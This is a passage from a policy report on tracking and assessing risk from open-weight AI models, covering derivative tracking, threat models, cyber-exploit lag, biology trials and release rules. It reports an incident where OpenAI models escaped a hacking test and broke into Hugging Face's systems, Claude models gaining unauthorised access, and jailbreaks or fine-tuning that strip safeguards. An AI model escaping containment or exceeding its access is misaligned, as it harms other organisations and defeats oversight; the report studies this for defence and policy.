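### What operators and incidents reveal

The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it, but victims of attacks and companies that run models for others have some of this information.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines how organisations monitor AI systems in use. The report, numbered AI 800-4, was published by NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people.

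The study explicitly leaves out the spread of models through the ecosystem. Its findings still matter to anyone tracking the ecosystem, who would depend on what individual operators notice and report. Operators report little, and participants didn't know where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Existing incident databases each use their own criteria, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Privacy commitments to customers can also prevent a company from sharing its logs. Some employers don't even know which AI services their staff use, especially on personal devices.

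A tracker can use three indirect signals, each with its own bias. Companies that run closed models see what people try to do with them, which gives early notice of new kinds of misuse. But a fall in misuse there could mean that offenders have moved to downloaded models. Public derivatives also reveal demand. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and a sudden rise in downloads of one would be a reason to test it. But the most capable attackers don't need to publish theirs. Incident reports show real harm, but only after the fact and only if investigators can identify the model. The Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed exchange for such reports would help most with identifying the model, because members could compare findings.

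Companies could do more by checking their own systems. In their November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party devote one of five groups of recommendations, "Know What Is Running", to this. An outside tracker can't look inside a company's network, so the company or its suppliers would have to keep the inventory of models. A useful entry would identify the exact file and give the model's declared parent and the result of an ancestry test. A product name alone wouldn't be enough, since a supplier may have renamed the model.

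### Leading indicators since 2024

The US government considered early warnings before most of these tools existed. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, recommended a monitoring framework based on "leading indicators" of risk from future open-weight models. One indicator was the capability of the leading closed models, because open-weight models would probably reach similar performance "within months or years".

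Epoch AI, CAISI and AISI now regularly measure the lag between closed and open-weight models, and a case from 2026 shows how this indicator can work. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. In September, according to the House committees, an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (which the committees call Zhipu) could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anyone who took the April announcement as a warning had about five months to prepare.

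The indicator doesn't measure skills that a company keeps inside an unreleased model, and it can't predict what people will add to open-weight models. Model size is also a poor filter. NTIA's report covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, as the executive order behind it required, but the agency warned that smaller ones might catch up. DeepSeek's small distilled models did so in mathematics less than a year later.

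Indicators for the rest of the ecosystem are much less developed. There doesn't seem to be any regular public measure of what derivatives can do, or of how much capability a new harness adds to existing models.

### Scoring a whole class of tools

Biology offers a working example of an assessment that covers many developers at once. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. These are specialised programs that, for example, design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains the method in six steps:

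1. Divide the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design.
2. Search for tools. A literature search found 890, experts suggested 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131.
3. Shortlist the tools that might have frontier capabilities (367), then choose a varied set of 57.
4. Describe the landscape, including when and where developers released the tools and which stages of misuse they could affect.
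5. Score each of the 57 for capabilities relevant to misuse and for maturity and availability.
6. Combine the scores into a rating.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools selected from a list of 1,131 received the highest rating, red. Another 15 were rated amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. According to Zakaria, over 60 per cent of the red tools, or at least eight, were open source. The tools on the full list came from 76 countries, and the 57 selected came from 24. Most of the 57 were less than 18 months old at the time of the research.

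The researchers deliberately chose advanced tools, so the 23 per cent of finalists with a red rating isn't an estimate for biological tools in general. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed. Outsiders therefore can't easily check the ratings, and nobody else can repeat the work. Withholding the names is understandable, because a public ranking could guide people looking for the most dangerous tools.

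A more basic limit is that the index scores tools one at a time. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when a general-purpose AI plans the work and an agent runs the tools repeatedly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, likewise gives special attention to tools used by agents. A tool rated amber might therefore deserve a red rating once a capable agent can operate it. This means the index doesn't estimate C in the working definition.

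Ratings also go out of date quickly because most of the leading tools are so new. RAND is building an observatory to keep them current. It will eventually search the web for new tools automatically, use a specialised language model to sort them, and pass the important ones to experts. RAND will publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. Developers will be able to estimate the risk of their own tools with a calculator, though RAND says it won't serve as a safety certificate.

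### A tracking procedure

A government institute or a well-funded research group could combine these parts into a regular procedure.

The tracker would start with a list of about ten leading base models and review it every month. The list should include the best models at several sizes, down to those that run on a consumer graphics card. This step is routine, since Epoch AI and the government institutes already follow the leading releases.

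For each base model, the tracker would then choose perhaps 20 derivatives. Some should be the most downloaded, some should be chosen at random, and the rest should be suspicious, for instance because somebody removed their refusals or trained them on a dangerous subject. Ancestry tests would help find derivatives that don't name their parent. Researchers have tried those tests on small sets of models, but nobody seems to have drawn a sample like this and tested the models in it for dangerous capabilities.

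The third step is to test the models with the same tasks, harnesses and budgets every time, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the models. Two harnesses and three budgets give six set-ups, or 60 tests for ten base models. The 200 derivatives could first be tested in one low-budget set-up, and the ten best then tested in all six, for another 260 tests. At the $960 per test used above, all 320 tests would cost about $307,000, not counting staff. The low-budget test could miss a derivative that improves only with a larger budget, so a few derivatives suspected of this should go straight to all six set-ups.

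AISI has tried part of this step with its 70 short cybersecurity tasks. But a fixed harness gradually falls behind what attackers use, so the tracker should also run each round with the best harness available at the time and report that result separately.

Finally, some events should trigger a new test without waiting for the next round:

- a new base model beats the best one on the list
- a closed model shows a dangerous skill for the first time
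- a derivative with its safeguards removed suddenly becomes popular
- somebody publishes a much better harness or training method
- the cost of running large models falls sharply
- an incident report names an open-weight model

Testers respond quickly to major new models, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. There is no sign that anyone routinely retests older open-weight models when a better harness comes out or computing gets cheaper, although the institutes already have the models and tasks they would need.

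## How is a threat model built for capabilities that no single developer holds?

An assessor who knows which models and tools exist still needs a threat model to judge whether anyone could do serious harm with them. A threat model sets out the steps between a person with a harmful aim and the harm itself. In an attack on a hospital, for example, a criminal group might get a capable model, stop it from refusing harmful requests, connect it to hacking tools, break into the hospital's network and disrupt treatment before the staff can restore their systems. The assessor estimates how likely the group is to get through each step and looks for places where defenders could stop it.

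### When the steps have different suppliers

A company that assesses its own model can treat most of the chain as fixed and ask how much the model changes one or two steps. In an open ecosystem, other suppliers may be changing the remaining steps at the same time.

Suppose a group has to find a flaw, exploit it and then stay undetected for long enough to do damage. With existing tools, its chances at the three steps are 50, 20 and 50 per cent. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time:

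0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

Suppose a new open-weight model doubles the chance of success at the second step to 40 per cent, which raises the overall chance from 5 to 10 per cent. Separately, somebody publishes a harness that raises the chance at the third step to 80 per cent, which without the new model would raise the overall chance from 5 to 8 per cent. The model's developer would find an increase of 5 percentage points and the harness's maker an increase of 3, which add up to 8. But a group that has both succeeds 16 per cent of the time, an increase of 11 points. (The numbers are invented.) Because the chances multiply, an improvement at one step raises the overall chance more if someone else has already improved another.

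A threat model needs to describe the attacker as carefully as it lists the parts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, which makes their test results hard to compare. It proposes that evaluators specify six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two groups with $5,000 each pose very different threats if one consists of biologists with two years to work and the other of programmers with a weekend.

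Security teams already use catalogues of attackers' behaviour, such as MITRE ATT&CK. These describe what attackers have done, so they are less useful for combinations of parts that nobody has tried.

### Four dimensions of risk

In their framework of November 2026, Tse and colleagues sort the conditions for harm into four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where a model runs and who oversees it. The same weights may summarise notes on a hospital's server, with staff checking the results, or run unsupervised on a rented machine.
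- **Threat source:** who or what could set off the harm. This includes attackers, but also careless operators, faulty connections to other systems and a model that pursues the wrong goal.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible without its safeguards. The framework gives particular weight to bottleneck capabilities, whose presence or absence decides whether the harm can happen at all.
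- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for instance because companies that sell DNA check what their customers order.

The first three together determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a poorly prepared one. A developer can't make use of that difference, though, because published weights reach both. (The release zones that Tse and colleagues derive from this judgement belong to the next section.)

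The framework has no units or formula for weighing the dimensions against one another. Tse and colleagues want assessors to judge them together rather than set a separate test for each. That is probably realistic, given how little anyone can measure about resilience, but two assessors could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a release is safe.

### One team modifies a model and many people run it

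Under threat source, the framework distinguishes four tiers of actor by what they can do with downloaded weights.

| Actor | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run a model with existing software and use published jailbreaks or other ready-made tools, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model with public tools on a single server |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model, build agents around it and optimise the complete system |
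| Well-resourced actors | Do all of this with private data and about as much money and computing power as an AI developer |

Tse and colleagues' main point is that ordinary users don't need to be able to remove a model's safeguards, because one professional team can do it for everyone and publish the result. Assessing each tier separately could therefore make ordinary users look harmless when they aren't. In terms of ecosystem capability, the team has added a new modification *x* to the set that a hobbyist can reach, without the hobbyist having to do or pay for the work.

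The number of capable teams therefore matters less than whether any of them publishes. Suppose 200 teams could make a dangerous derivative of some model, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing one within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, but an assessor who looked only at a typical team would find a risk of 1 per cent.

Hardware limits this risk. The framework notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model the size of GLM-5 needs at least five processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour per processor, the hobbyist with $500 could rent them for 50 hours, which is enough for some attacks if the hobbyist can set up the model. A team that hosted its altered model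 and sold access would remove the need for setup, but it would also be easier to find.

### Why capability alone does not give the risk

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability, but it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not the same as the riskiest ones.

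Refusals can make a stronger model less useful for harmful tasks than a weaker one. Suppose a closed model can solve 60 per cent of a set of harmful tasks but refuses 95 per cent of requests, while an open-weight model can solve 45 per cent and refuses nothing. If refusals are unrelated to difficulty, the closed model will solve 3 per cent of the tasks for someone who simply asks, and the open-weight model will solve 45 per cent.

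SaferAI's hacking finding is the less solid of its two. If Opus 4.7 didn't complete the hacking benchmark, the comparison with it must rest on partial results or other evidence. CAISI's assessment was more mixed. It found that GLM-5.2 helped with exploit development and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but was potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

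Results were similar for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Other attacks do work on closed models. According to The Next Web, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit, collected hundreds of jailbreaks for two such models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Each jailbreak works on many kinds of request, though the companies can patch them.

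For an open-weight model, refusals matter mainly to ordinary users. A skilled developer can remove them within hours, so a model that refuses nothing saves that developer little time. Stronger refusals in GLM-5.2 would have held up ordinary users only until somebody published a version without them. For a closed model, the filters and refusals apply to every tier of user that can't find a jailbreak, so they matter much more in the threat model.

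### The lag as preparation time

If a closed model gains a dangerous skill before open-weight models do, defenders can use it first. They can find flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers have anything comparable. How much time they really have depends on more than the lag:

time left = L − D − F

*L* is the lag between the closed model and open weights of similar ability. *D* is the delay before a defender can use the closed model, and *F* is the time it takes to fix a flaw and install the update everywhere. Subtracting *D* and *F* from *L* gives the time available for finding the flaws.

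Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so *L* can be set at 150 days. This fits the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in cybersecurity. A figure for *F* comes from Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme. According to its 2026 review of the months after the Mythos announcement, the median time to fully resolve a flaw in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. The delays in access and the hospital's 120 days below are assumptions.

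| Defender | L | D | F | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner with access from the first day | 150 | 0 | 43 | 107 |
| Company that waits two months for access | 150 | 60 | 43 | 47 |
| The same company, if the lag is only four months | 120 | 60 | 43 | 17 |
| Hospital that waits two months and updates slowly | 150 | 60 | 120 | −30 |

The partner has three and a half months to search for flaws, but the hospital has no time, because even a flaw it learned about on its first day with the model would stay unpatched for a month after attackers got their model. In practice a hospital relies on its software suppliers to find flaws, but it still has to install their updates.

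Even 43 days is probably optimistic for flaws that AI finds. It is a median, so half of cases take longer, and it covers flaws that attackers are already using, which organisations have a strong reason to fix quickly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which Fasano and colleagues credit with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Fixes have come more slowly. Aspen Digital cites Anthropic's figures for a scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the scan had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530, and maintainers had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

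At 75 fixes in roughly six weeks, fixing all 1,587 would take almost two and a half years. The pace may well have risen after May, since many fixes would have been in progress. Still, a longer lag helps little if a maintainer already has more reports than they can handle, and *F* grows as the queue does.

Defenders also need time to learn how to use a model. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes Mozilla's rapid progress in finding flaws to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering their output. A defender who gets the same model without those techniques will find fewer flaws in the same time.

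Harnesses can shorten the lag for attackers too. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos used a harness with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce some of Mythos's findings. This was good news for defenders without access to Mythos. But if a harness can do as much for an open-weight model, *L* ends when the model and harness together are good enough, which may be months before any open-weight model matches the closed one by itself.

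### Firefox, where the time had run out

The calculation assumes that attackers have to find flaws themselves. But once a developer publishes a fix, anyone can study it to learn what was wrong. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear in the code before users receive the update, an interval called the patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what GLM-5.3 could do in that interval. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who visited the attacker's web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped them.

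An attacker starting from nothing would have paid more than $1,000. The project spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment, or almost $17,000 for each of six versions. But much of that is a one-time cost, and if one team published its set-up, the next attacker would need only the $1,000. Published derivatives create the same problem, except that here the team would be passing on a harness instead of weights.

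The open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had also overtaken what a leading closed model could do earlier in the year. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to turn Firefox flaws into attacks, it succeeded in only two cases out of several hundred attempts, at a total cost of about $4,000. Those two attacks were crude and worked only in Anthropic's test environment. GLM-5.3 succeeded against current versions of the browser, although the tasks were not identical, so the costs can't be compared directly.

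For this kind of attack, the lag no longer gives defenders any time, because the open-weight model already exists. Users need to get the update before an attacker finishes building the attack. Firefox now ships updates every week. If a fix appears in the public code seven days before the update and an attack takes two days to build, users are exposed for five days, plus however long they take to install the update. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late, but that helps less when a model can work from the fix itself.

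Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. They spent a similar sum attacking Google's Chrome without success, but don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open-weight models. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

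### Biology and the steps that models don't supply

In hacking, a model can carry out most of the steps in an attack itself. A biological attack also requires physical work, and one step that is likely to fail can keep the overall chance of success low. If a novice has an 80 per cent chance of finding the right information but a 1 per cent chance of completing the laboratory work, the overall chance is 0.8 per cent, and perfect information would raise it only to 1 per cent.

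Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory with 153 novices, in one group with access to language models and one without. Both groups had little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 out of a possible 30. Their tasks modeled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic code. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, access to language models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, although those with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

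A likely explanation is that the models supplied instructions but not manual skill or the experience to notice when something has gone wrong. So in a threat model, a high score on written biology questions shouldn't count as evidence that a novice can do the laboratory work.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If the two groups were equal in size and 10 per cent of the people without AI finished, about 27 per cent of those with AI would have to finish for a trial of this size to detect the difference four times out of five. The result also applies only to novices. Someone trained in a neighbouring field already has some of the manual skill and may need only the knowledge that a model can provide.

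Evidence from newer models is less reassuring, though most of it concerns work at a computer. The same review cites a 2026 study with eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. OpenAI's o4-mini-high also wrote and ran a protocol on a liquid-handling robot, which joined pieces of DNA in a real laboratory.

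The robot replaces some of the manual skill that the novices lacked, so a threat model that treats laboratory work as a fixed obstacle would have to be revised if automated laboratories became cheap and easy to rent. But the robot's owner can check who the customers are and what they order, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

No completed laboratory trial seems to have used the strong open-weight models of late 2026. The trial with 153 novices therefore remains the best evidence on the physical steps, although it used models that are now more than a year old.

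### Should the model include loss of control?

The chains so far begin with someone who wants to cause harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and it needs no such person. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse than selling access to a closed model. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. (They do count a misaligned model among the possible threat sources, so the exclusion isn't complete.)

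Some assessments include loss of control. The developer Reflection assessed its open-weight model Beam for it and rated the risk "Limited". According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), there was no material loss of people's ability to monitor, evaluate and control the model. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which rates models against the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, has a category for loss of control alongside weapons, hacking and manipulation. In one of its tests, models choose between answers about whether they want power, resources or survival. Their choices are weak evidence, since a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does as an agent.

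The February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that open release increases the danger. A company such as Anthropic can build good methods for controlling its own models, but those methods don't control the open-weight models that many other people run, often with few or no safeguards. Even if an open-weight model is no more likely to misbehave than a closed one, more of its operators may fail to notice misbehavior, and nobody can switch off every copy.

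The essay also quotes an opposing view from Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*. He expects the best closed systems to be so far ahead by the time it matters that their owners could detect and stop whatever people do with open-weight models. The essay replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of AI users, which no country could set up quickly or alone, and that closed models aren't far enough ahead. The lags measured in 2026 support the second point for now, but they don't show what would happen if closed companies suddenly began to advance much faster.

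The clearest incident so far involved a closed developer. According to Aspen Digital, the intruder in Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. They spent about two and a half days there. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

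These incidents support Tse and colleagues on the narrow question, because the models that got out of control were closed. But they also show that a capable agent can break into other organisations without anyone intending it, even when a leading company is running the test. OpenAI could identify its own models within days, but someone running an open-weight model privately might have no logs to check and might not come forward. That seems reason enough to include loss of control in an ecosystem's threat model, as a separate chain that starts with a careless operator, while admitting that nobody has measured how much open release adds to the risk.

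### How open models strengthen defenders

Open-weight models also increase societal resilience. A defender can inspect the model, adapt it and run it on its own machines, without sending sensitive data to another company or depending on that company's rules. Hugging Face benefited from this in July, when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in after commercial models had refused to help.

Cost also matters. Aspen Digital cites tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at half the cost. Defenders also have the advantages of legitimate access to their own systems, more computing power and far more people. Aspen Digital therefore wants the US government to help operators of critical infrastructure get models and harnesses, and to train staff to judge the results. It warns that without that training, a model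 that reports thousands of possible flaws mostly produces noise.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that defenders have to guard against every route because an attacker needs only one success, and that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust in their most important systems. It cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

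Delangue and Papadatos may each be right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face had skilled staff, its own hardware and an urgent need for analysis, so an open-weight model gave it what it was missing. A hospital that takes four months to install an update would gain very little from a better tool for finding flaws until it could install the fixes faster, and its attackers can download the same tool.

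## How should release decisions and rules take the ecosystem into account?

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone, from Hugging Face's security team to a gang that attacks hospitals, and can't reverse that decision. Most advice on whether to publish starts from marginal risk, the risk that the release adds, but critics want developers to also consider absolute risk, the total risk after the release. The same model can be acceptable by one measure and unacceptable by the other.

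### The case for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the argument for marginal risk in detail. Long before anyone published a language model's weights, people could look up pathogens on the web, send fraudulent emails and doctor photographs. A study showing that an open-weight model can help with one of these things therefore doesn't show that its release made anyone less safe. The researchers listed six steps for a study that could:

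1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

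They then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of the steps. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but none could show by itself that open weights had increased the risk. The gaps also helped explain why researchers disagreed so much, since they had examined different steps.

The method doesn't always favour release. In a preliminary analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others could then use that model with far less skill than Photoshop requires.

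Their conclusion about software flaws depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are a good reason to repeat the analysis.

By January 2025, there was a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by this marginal measure, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). However, assessors need a shared baseline for such comparisons and often struggle to establish one, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their method wasn't a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, account for what is lost by withholding it, or cover unforeseen dangers.

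### Ten releases that each pass

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than 3 percentage points to a group's chance of success at a harmful task. The chance starts at 5 per cent, and ten developers publish models one after another, each adding 2 points. (The numbers are invented.) Every model is assessed correctly and passes, but the chance still rises to 25 per cent because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

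*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published when it released gpt-oss, advises developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases could push capabilities to high or critical levels without any clear jump. Tse and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the same warning, that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

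Refusing a release achieves little if people can already download a true equivalent, because the new model adds nothing. This common objection doesn't apply to the example, in which every model adds 2 points and refusing any of them would have kept the total lower.

Small improvements are hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 5 to 7 per cent, an assessor would need about 2,200 independent attempts with the new model and another 2,200 without it. For hacking tasks at $10 an attempt, that would cost $44,000, which a large developer can afford, but a laboratory trial with 4,400 people isn't feasible. A developer that ran a smaller test would probably find no significant difference, and the next nine developers to do so might not find one either.

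A new model can also add to the ecosystem's capability when an existing model has the same score. If the new one runs on a cheaper machine, it raises capability for people with small budgets and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. An assessor who says that an equivalent exists should therefore specify who can already use it.

### Repairing the rule

A regulator could set a fixed date for the baseline, cap the total, or review the trend periodically. The table applies each remedy to the ten invented releases. A model that fails is not published, so the next developer starts from the same total.

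| Rule | Releases that pass | Final chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 points above the level just before the release | All ten | 25% |
| Less than 3 points above the level at the start | The first | 7% |
| Total may not exceed 15% | The first five | 15% |
| The original rule, with a review after every fourth release that stops further increases if the total has risen by more than 6 points | The first four | 13% |

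Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests imagining "otherwise" as a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023. Comparing against a fixed date reveals a large total change even when each new model improves only a little. But the comparison gets harder every year because fewer people work without newer tools.

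A ceiling limits total risk, which is what matters to potential victims. But someone has to choose the acceptable level and then measure an absolute probability, which nobody knows how to do well for rare catastrophes. A ceiling also works badly if some developers ignore it. Suppose a company in another country publishes a model that raises the chance of catastrophe to 17 per cent, above the ceiling. A law-abiding developer with an identical model would add no risk, yet the ceiling would forbid its release. The public would lose the model's benefits without being any safer. A fixed baseline has the same defect.

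Periodic review, which Tse and colleagues recommend, is the easiest to introduce because it doesn't change the rule for individual releases. But reviewers can't withdraw what developers have already published. In the example, they find an 8-point rise when they would have liked to stop it at 6.

A combined rule would avoid some of these problems. The regulator could cap the total increase since a fixed date, at 10 points for example, but count only what each release adds to what people can already get. Five models that each added 2 points would reach the cap and a sixth would fail, while a model that added nothing would pass at any time. But developers would have a reason to rush to release before others reached the cap, and the regulator would still need tests that can detect a 2-point increase.

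### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers of closed models face a similar problem. If one company blocks a dangerous use but a rival with an equally good model doesn't, people can use the rival's model instead.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its safety testing, that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The clause may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules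 post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy began to separate what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to bringing the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, but aims to do so where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are too. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this hasn't happened yet.

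GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't keep. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless, and Anthropic's commitments become stricter when its rivals are careful. The two policies support each other if every developer is careful, but one careless developer can undermine both.

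Suppose companies A and B have safeguards that rate 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each is allowed to drop to one point above its weakest rival. Company C releases a comparable model with safeguards that rate 3, so A and B can both drop to 4. If C later drops to 1, they can drop to 2. Each company can say that its change hardly increased the overall risk, because C's model was already available. This is the ten-release problem again, with safeguards weakening instead of models improving.

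Open-weight models make this problem worse, because nobody can restore the safeguards on weights that people have already downloaded. A and B lose their justification if C's model is closed and C repairs its filters, but if C has published the weights, the justification lasts as long as the model is competitive. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, could serve as a permanent reason to weaken cybersecurity filters on models of that level. A clause would be safer if it covered only the task on which the rival's model is equally good and expired after a few months unless the company repeated the comparison.

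Taken literally, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also rule out open release of any model that reaches CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the developer of such a model should argue convincingly that the model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require restrictions that are hard to get around and protection against theft of the weights. A developer that publishes the weights can offer neither, so it would have to show that the model lacks the capability even after others have modified it.

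### Tests that match the release

Few open-weight developers publish evidence of that kind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and don't account for the distinct risks of open weights. It proposes four "proportional" approaches to evaluation and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

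Given this count, outsiders can seldom use a developer's own tests to work out what a release adds once people have modified it. The count doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous, because it measures what developers do. Many of them may be too weak to matter.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from an international scientific exchange, likewise holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. It adds that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering. A developer could therefore meet every current recommendation and still miss that behaviour.

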